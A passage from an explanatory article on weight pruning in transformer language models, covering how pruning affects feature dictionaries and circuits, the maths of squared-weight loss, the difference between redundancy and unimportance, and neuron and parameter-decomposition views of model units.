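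The table gives their results for Gemma 2 2B at 50% sparsity, averaged over all layers. The last two rows are from intervention tests, in which researchers switch off the features tied to one concept. Higher scores are better in every row.

| Measure | Unpruned | Magnitude | Wanda | SparseGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variation the dictionary reproduces | 0.881 | 0.793 | 0.863 | 0.847 |
| Removal of an unwanted association | 0.284 | 0.182 | 0.250 | 0.230 |
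| Effect on the chosen concept only | 0.0450 | 0.0131 | 0.0330 | 0.0325 |

The theory correctly predicts that magnitude pruning would do worst, but not that Wanda would do slightly better than SparseGPT. Good reconstruction also doesn't rule out other damage. After pruning with Wanda, the dictionary reproduced almost as much variation as before, but switching off features became noticeably less precise. The middle layers were damaged most, even though pruning them caused the smallest direct changes, so their damage probably came from earlier layers.

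These pruned models predicted text poorly, with perplexities of 212 for Wanda and 141 for SparseGPT. Many feature directions can evidently remain in use after a model has lost much of its ability. A working dictionary therefore shows that the pruned model's internal values still resemble the original's, but not that the model still uses them in the same way.

### An intact circuit that chooses the wrong name

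*Mechanistic Failure Modes of Weight Pruning in Transformer Language Models* (Faumi and Sumanathilaka, 2026) starts from a circuit that other researchers had identified in GPT-2. The circuit has 26 attention heads and completes sentences such as "Mary and John went to the shop, and John handed a drink to" with "Mary". Some heads detect that John appears twice, others steer attention away from the repeated name, and "name mover" heads copy the remaining name to the output.

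Removing half the attention heads by magnitude deleted the parts of the circuit that write the answer, and accuracy fell from 94.8% to 45.7%, close to guessing. The experiments removed whole attention heads or feed-forward neurons, without retraining, so the results may not apply to deleting single weights.

Removing 30% of the feed-forward neurons left all 26 heads in place, yet accuracy fell further, to 17.7%. The name movers still copied names, but they copied the wrong one. One gave 65% of its attention to the repeated name and 5% to the correct one. The name movers had raised the correct name's score by 3.58 relative to the wrong name's, but now they lowered it by 1.10. The presence of all a circuit's parts therefore doesn't show that the circuit still works.

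Ordinary tests also showed that the model was badly damaged, with perplexity on simple stories rising from 11.5 to 74.6. But ranking the damage by perplexity gave the wrong order. Removing 30% of the heads at random raised perplexity further, to 140.1, yet accuracy on the names was higher in that case, at 36.4%.

Faumi and Sumanathilaka attribute the reversal to the loss of the largest neurons, which they think supply the heads with the position of each name. But their method removes the neurons with the *smallest* weights, so this can't be the cause. A simpler explanation is that the wrong name appears twice in the sentence. The heads that steer attention away from the repeated name kept only 21% of their direct effect on the answer, so the name movers would tend to copy the name that occurs more often. This would also explain why 11 of the 12 pruned models chose the wrong name more than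 half the time, including some that had lost neurons or heads at random.

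## What the cases share, and what prunability says about how computation is distributed

Every method covered so far deletes the weights whose removal it predicts will do the least harm. The methods differ in which error they are meant to keep low, how much of the Hessian they use, and how they adjust the remaining weights.

| Method | Error it estimates | Hessian | Compensation | Sparsity reached |
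|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal Brain Damage, 1989 | Whole network | Diagonal | Retraining | About 60%, digit reader |
| Optimal Brain Surgeon, 1992 | Whole network | Full | Formula, plus retraining on NETtalk | 62–90%, MONK's problems; 72%, NETtalk |
| Magnitude pruning, 2015 | None | None | Retraining | 89%, AlexNet |
| Lottery tickets, 2018 | None | None | Retraining from the starting weights | 97%, small digit classifier |
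| SparseGPT, 2023 | One layer | Full, shared by all rows | Formula | 50–60%, OPT-175B |
| Wanda, 2023 | One layer | Diagonal | None | 50%, LLaMA-65B |

Sun and colleagues point out that Wanda simplifies SparseGPT in the same way that Optimal Brain Damage simplifies Optimal Brain Surgeon, by ignoring the interactions between weights. This greatly reduces the computation in both cases. For a layer of width $d$, the computation needed to score the weights grows with $d^2$ for Wanda and $d^3$ for SparseGPT.

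The figures in the last column can't be ranked against each other because the networks, tests and accepted losses all differ. For example, AlexNet lost no accuracy at 89% sparsity, while LLaMA-65B's perplexity rose by 28% at 50% sparsity. Still, among the networks with millions of weights or more, only the retrained ones exceeded about 60% sparsity.

### Four reasons a weight can be removable

A weight may contribute almost nothing, like those connected to the blank edges of the image in Han and colleagues' small digit classifier. Pruning can delete such a weight without adjusting any others.

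Other weights may carry the same signal as a deleted one. SparseGPT and Optimal Brain Surgeon depend on this, as does the three-weight example. In OPT-1.3B, adjusting the remaining weights repaired most of the damage from pruning, even when the deleted weights were chosen by magnitude alone.

Pruning may also do harm that is too small for the test to detect or outside what it covers. LLaMA-65B's average accuracy barely changed after pruning with Wanda, although its perplexity rose. Other pruned models kept good average accuracy but lost much of their ability to recall facts or write code.

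Finally, retraining may rebuild what the deletion destroyed, which is how AlexNet got from 50% sparsity to 89%.

These reasons often apply together, and their relative importance differs between models. After Wanda pruned LLaMA-7B to 50% sparsity, further training repaired most of the damage, but SparseGPT's weight updates repaired none. On OPT-1.3B, by contrast, adjusting each layer's weights worked well.

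### How much follows from the spread of weight sizes

Even a layer with no organised computation would be prunable to some extent. Suppose a neuron computes $y=\sum_j w_jx_j$ from uncorrelated inputs with mean zero and equal variance $\sigma^2$. Its average squared output is $\sigma^2\sum_j w_j^2$, and deleting a set $R$ of weights causes an average squared error of $\sigma^2\sum_{j\in R}w_j^2$. The error as a fraction of the average squared output is therefore the deleted weights' share of the sum of the squared weights.

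Now suppose the weights follow a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation 1. To delete a share $c$ of them, smallest first, magnitude pruning uses the threshold $t$ for which a share $c$ lies between $-t$ and $t$. Integrating by parts gives the squared weight it removes:

$$\int_{-t}^{t}w^2\varphi(w)\,dw=c-2t\,\varphi(t),\qquad \varphi(w)=\frac{e^{-w^2/2}}{\sqrt{2\pi}}$$

The total squared weight is 1, so this is also the share of squared weight removed. At 50% sparsity, $t$ is 0.674 and $\varphi(t)$ is 0.318, so the share is 0.5 − 0.429 = 0.071.

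| Sparsity | Squared weight lost, smallest first | Squared weight lost, random deletion | Cost of the next weight, relative to the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7% | 50% | 0.45 |
| 60% | 13% | 60% | 0.71 |
| 70% | 22% | 70% | 1.07 |
| 80% | 35% | 80% | 1.64 |
| 90% | 56% | 90% | 2.71 |

After the neuron loses the smaller half of its weights, its output still has a correlation of 0.96 with the original. The same would be true of an untrained layer filled with random normal numbers. The last column, $t^2$, also helps explain why pruning curves tend to start flat and then steepen. Removing the first half of the weights adds little squared error, but by 80% sparsity each further deletion adds more than one and a half times as much as deleting an average weight would.

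*Pruning vs Quantization* (Kuzmin, Nagel and colleagues, 2023) uses the same integral and describes many networks' weights as roughly normal. It reports a signal-to-noise ratio of 5.6 decibels at 75% sparsity, which means pruning removes 28% of the total squared weight.

How much of the sum of squared weights pruning removes depends on how the weights are distributed. If all the weights had the same absolute value, deleting any half of them would remove 50% of the sum. If they were spread evenly between −1 and 1, deleting the half closest to zero would remove 12.5%. With a Laplace distribution, which has more very small and very large values than a normal one, it would remove only 3.3%.

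By the same calculation, deleting a random 10% of the weights removes 10% of the total squared weight, which is more than deleting the smallest 50% removes. WizardMath-13B's collapse after losing a random 10% of its weights is therefore compatible with the finding that similar models still work after losing half of their weights when a method chooses them well.

Real language models break the assumptions, though, because their inputs differ greatly in scale and are correlated.

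The calculation also covers only one layer, and networks differ in whether they can tolerate an error of 7% in every layer. Frantar and Alistarh found that magnitude pruning preserved OPT-175B's accuracy only up to 10% sparsity and ruined the model beyond 30%. Sejnowski and Rosenberg's NETtalk was much sturdier. It tolerated random changes of up to 0.5 in weights that averaged 0.8. The average square of those changes was 0.083, which is at most 13% of the average squared weight, the same figure the table gives for 60% sparsity. No weights had been deleted, so NETtalk was tolerating small errors in general, and some of the success of pruning may come from the same tolerance.

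A network that can lose half its weights may still depend heavily on a few of them, and mass pruning succeeds because it leaves those few in place. In *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) found individual outlier weights whose removal raises perplexity by orders of magnitude. *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* confirms this in five models. Zeroing the weights identified in OLMo-7B raised its perplexity from 9.59 to 42,024.

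### Half the weights is not half the information

A pruned network contains information in the positions of its zeros as well as in the values of its remaining weights. If a mask removes a share $s$ of the weights and every such mask is equally likely, recording it takes about

$$-s\log_2 s-(1-s)\log_2(1-s)$$

bits per original weight. That is 1 bit at 50% sparsity, 0.97 at 60% and 0.47 at 90%. The 2:4 pattern allows six arrangements in each group of four weights, so it takes $\log_2(6)/4$, or 0.65 bits per weight. These are upper limits. A mask with a regular pattern, such as one that deletes every weight from the blank edge of an image, takes less space to describe.

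The 16 bits of a weight are not all equally useful. Kuzmin and colleagues compared two ways to cut the storage of normally distributed weights to a quarter. Rounding every weight from 16 bits to 4 gave a signal-to-noise ratio of 19.1 decibels, an error of about 1.2% of the squared weight. Keeping a quarter of the weights at full precision gave an error of 28%, even though the comparison did not count the space for the mask that records which weights were kept. For these weights, far more of the excess storage was in their precision than in their number.

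The half-pruned OPT-175B with four-bit weights needed three bits per original weight, so removing half the weights cut storage by only a quarter compared with an unpruned four-bit model.

The mask can also contain much of what the network learned, as supermasks show. Magnitude pruning, however, derives the mask entirely from the trained weights, so the mask preserves some of the original network's information, namely which weights were large, but adds none.

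Kuzmin and colleagues also compared rounding with pruning on trained networks, and rounding usually did better. Pruning was sometimes better at very high compression, particularly when a layer had many extreme weights. Extreme weights make the rounding steps wider, while magnitude pruning leaves those weights unchanged.

### Unimportant weights and backups

Pruning methods remove the weights that matter least, so if a network still works after losing half of its weights, the simplest explanation is that those weights were doing little. People often take prunability as evidence of redundancy instead, reasoning that the network held spare copies of what it needed and that the remaining half could therefore do the work of both.

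Suppose two networks have 20 weights each. In the first, ten weights produce the output and the other ten have no effect on it. In the second, ten weights duplicate the other ten. A good pruning method can remove half the weights from either network, if it doubles the remaining weights in the second. The difference appears only when someone deletes the other ten weights instead. The second network still works after the same doubling, but the first fails.

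Showing that a network has a backup therefore requires removing something important and finding that the network still performs its task. In the normal-distribution example, deleting the larger half of the weights would remove 93% of the sum of squared weights, so the smaller half could hardly serve as a backup.

Compensation is better evidence of redundancy, because it shows that other inputs carry much of a deleted input's signal. But the remaining weights often have to change before the network can use that signal. SparseGPT shows that a formula can build a replacement by adjusting those weights, but it doesn't show that the trained network already had a working one.

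Removing one part at a time can mislead as well. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, give the example of two components whose effects cancel. A network can lose both without any change in its output, but not either one alone. Backups behave in the opposite way:

| How A and B are related | Remove A only | Remove B only | Remove both |
|---|---|---|---|
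| Neither matters | No change | No change | No change |
| Each can replace the other | No change | No change | Output fails |
| Their effects cancel | Output changes | Output changes | No change |

A pruned network corresponds only to the last column. If it still works, the deleted weights may have been unimportant, or they may have cancelled, like the contributions of −0.2 and +0.3 in the first made-up layer of this article. Restoring random subsets of the deleted weights can help tell which. The network should still work with any subset restored if the weights were unimportant, but it should get worse if they cancelled and only some of them are restored.

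Bushnaq and colleagues apply this stricter standard and include combinations that a program picks to do as much harm as possible. In a post narrated by LessWrong (Curated & Popular) (2026), they wrote that this check seemed important for finding the parts a model really uses, and that it casts some doubt on the subnetworks most other methods find. Drori's circuits worked on the examples used to find them but not on others, which is a reason to take that doubt seriously.

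There is some direct evidence that language models recall facts in more than one way. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) chose neurons that contribute to a fact and changed what those neurons did. They usually had to change many neurons before the model got the fact wrong. This comes closer to testing for backup than pruning does, because the neurons were relevant to the answer. The result could still mean that many neurons each add a little to the right answer, which scores well above the alternatives, and that none of them can replace another.

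Other connections seem to have no adequate backup. When Zhang restored the deleted weights in one class's circuit, the network regained most of its lost performance on that class, so the remaining weights had evidently not taken over their function. Redundancy probably varies widely within a network, and a single sparsity figure averages over that variation.

### A weight is not a mechanism

The number of nonzero weights in a layer is also a poor measure of how many separate operations the layer performs. A rank-one matrix with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns can be written as $uv^{\top}$, where $u$ and $v$ are lists of 1,000 numbers. If none of those numbers is zero, the matrix has one million nonzero entries, yet it performs only one operation, which is to measure how much of the pattern $v$ is in the input and write that amount of the pattern $u$ to the output. The identity matrix of the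 same size has only 1,000 nonzero entries, but it carries 1,000 independent signals from input to output.

Deleting weights can even increase the number of independent operations:

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix}\ \longrightarrow\ \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

The matrix on the left adds its two inputs and sends the sum to both outputs. The matrix on the right has half as many nonzero weights but keeps the two inputs separate. A sparser layer is therefore not necessarily simpler, which fits Zhang's finding that pruning left circuits about as large as before.

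#### Neurons as units

One reply is that neurons, rather than weights, are the natural units, because the nonlinear function acts on each hidden neuron separately and not on arbitrary combinations of neurons. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) argues that neurons are much easier to understand than most researchers had thought. It gives a preliminary estimate for the language model Qwen3-32B, counting each neuron's positive and negative activations separately. About 90% have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. A 2023 project that Cammarata started at OpenAI had found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable in an older model.

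Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis, and the percentages depend on what counts as one job and on how weak an activation must be to be ignored. Shone and Dunlap, working in a programme at Anthropic, reached a compatible result by looking at what neurons add to a model's output instead of what activates them. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds the name "John" for both the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, though these contexts have little in common.

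Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that circuits made of feed-forward neurons are as sparse as circuits made of sparse autoencoder features. If that is right, researchers may not need a separate dictionary of features to trace a circuit.

Even if single neurons are meaningful, it doesn't follow that single weights are. A neuron in a large model has thousands of incoming weights, and Wanda at 50% sparsity removes half of each neuron's incoming weights while keeping every neuron. The network still works after this, which shows that its neurons can function with fewer inputs, but not that it needs fewer neurons.

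A network can also use few neurons at a time and still need nearly all of them. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model that sends each token through only some of its feed-forward blocks, called experts. They zeroed the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the chosen experts, and the loss rose by only 2.9%. Permanent pruning can't exploit this kind of sparsity, because they selected neurons anew each time the model ran, and a neuron zeroed for one token could be essential for the next. As a rough illustration, if each token needed a random 7.8% of the neurons, only about 2% would remain unused after 50 tokens.

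inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated the measurement on 23 open models, allowing the same 2.9% rise in loss. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons for each token. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. However, the number of neurons needed rose about twentyfold, so the computation for one token may be harder to follow in the larger model even though it is sparser.

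#### Dividing the weights into components

Parameter decomposition looks for units in the weights without assuming that they are neurons or individual weights. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) proposed writing all of a network's weights as a sum of components, each as simple as possible, so that only a few are needed for any one input. Each component had as many values as the whole network has weights, which took too much memory for large models. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) used rank-one matrices as components instead. According to *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025), the newer method also replaced a fixed rule for choosing the active components with a function trained to predict how important each one is.

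Bushnaq and colleagues developed this into a method that can decompose a small language model. For each weight matrix, they train a set of rank-one pieces that add up to approximately the original:

$$W\approx\sum_c u_cv_c^{\top}$$

A second network estimates an importance $g_c$ between 0 and 1 for each piece at each position in the text. The program then multiplies each piece by a number $m_c$ between $g_c$ and 1. An essential piece, with $g_c=1$, stays unchanged, while a piece with $g_c=0$ can be scaled down by any amount or removed. Training penalises high importances, so that few pieces count as necessary, and any change in the model's predictions. The program picks some values of $m_c$ at random and searches for others that change the predictions most.

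Neurons are a special case of this scheme, because the incoming weights of one neuron, with zeros everywhere else in the matrix, form a rank-one matrix whose output goes to a single coordinate. The decomposition can find neurons if they are the best units, but it can also find operations that several neurons share. In the attention layers, the pieces typically span several heads.

The model had four layers and 67 million weights, about 28 million of them in the 24 matrices that were decomposed. About 10,000 pieces remained in use after training, and an average of 205 of them, or 2.1%, were needed at each position in the text. Each piece in the feed-forward layers was defined by only 3,840 numbers but could have nonzero values in all 2.4 million entries of its matrix. Deleting the smallest entries of such a matrix would therefore tend to remove a little of many pieces rather than a few whole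 ones.

The decomposition is only approximate. The original model had a loss of 2.71. The loss was 2.72 with all the pieces switched on, but 2.94 with only those given an importance above zero, a level the original model had reached after about 12% of its training. The importance estimates also failed under stronger attacks. A 20-step search for harmful combinations produced a divergence of 0.83 from the original predictions, while a 160-step search produced 25.3. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete robustness would not be desirable, but the model clearly needs more than the 205 pieces in some of these combinations.

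Applying a decomposition like this to a network before pruning could help show whether pruning deletes content or adds a general error, which benchmarks have left open. It would be deleting content if the mask mostly removed particular pieces, and adding a general error if the mask removed a similar small share of nearly every piece.
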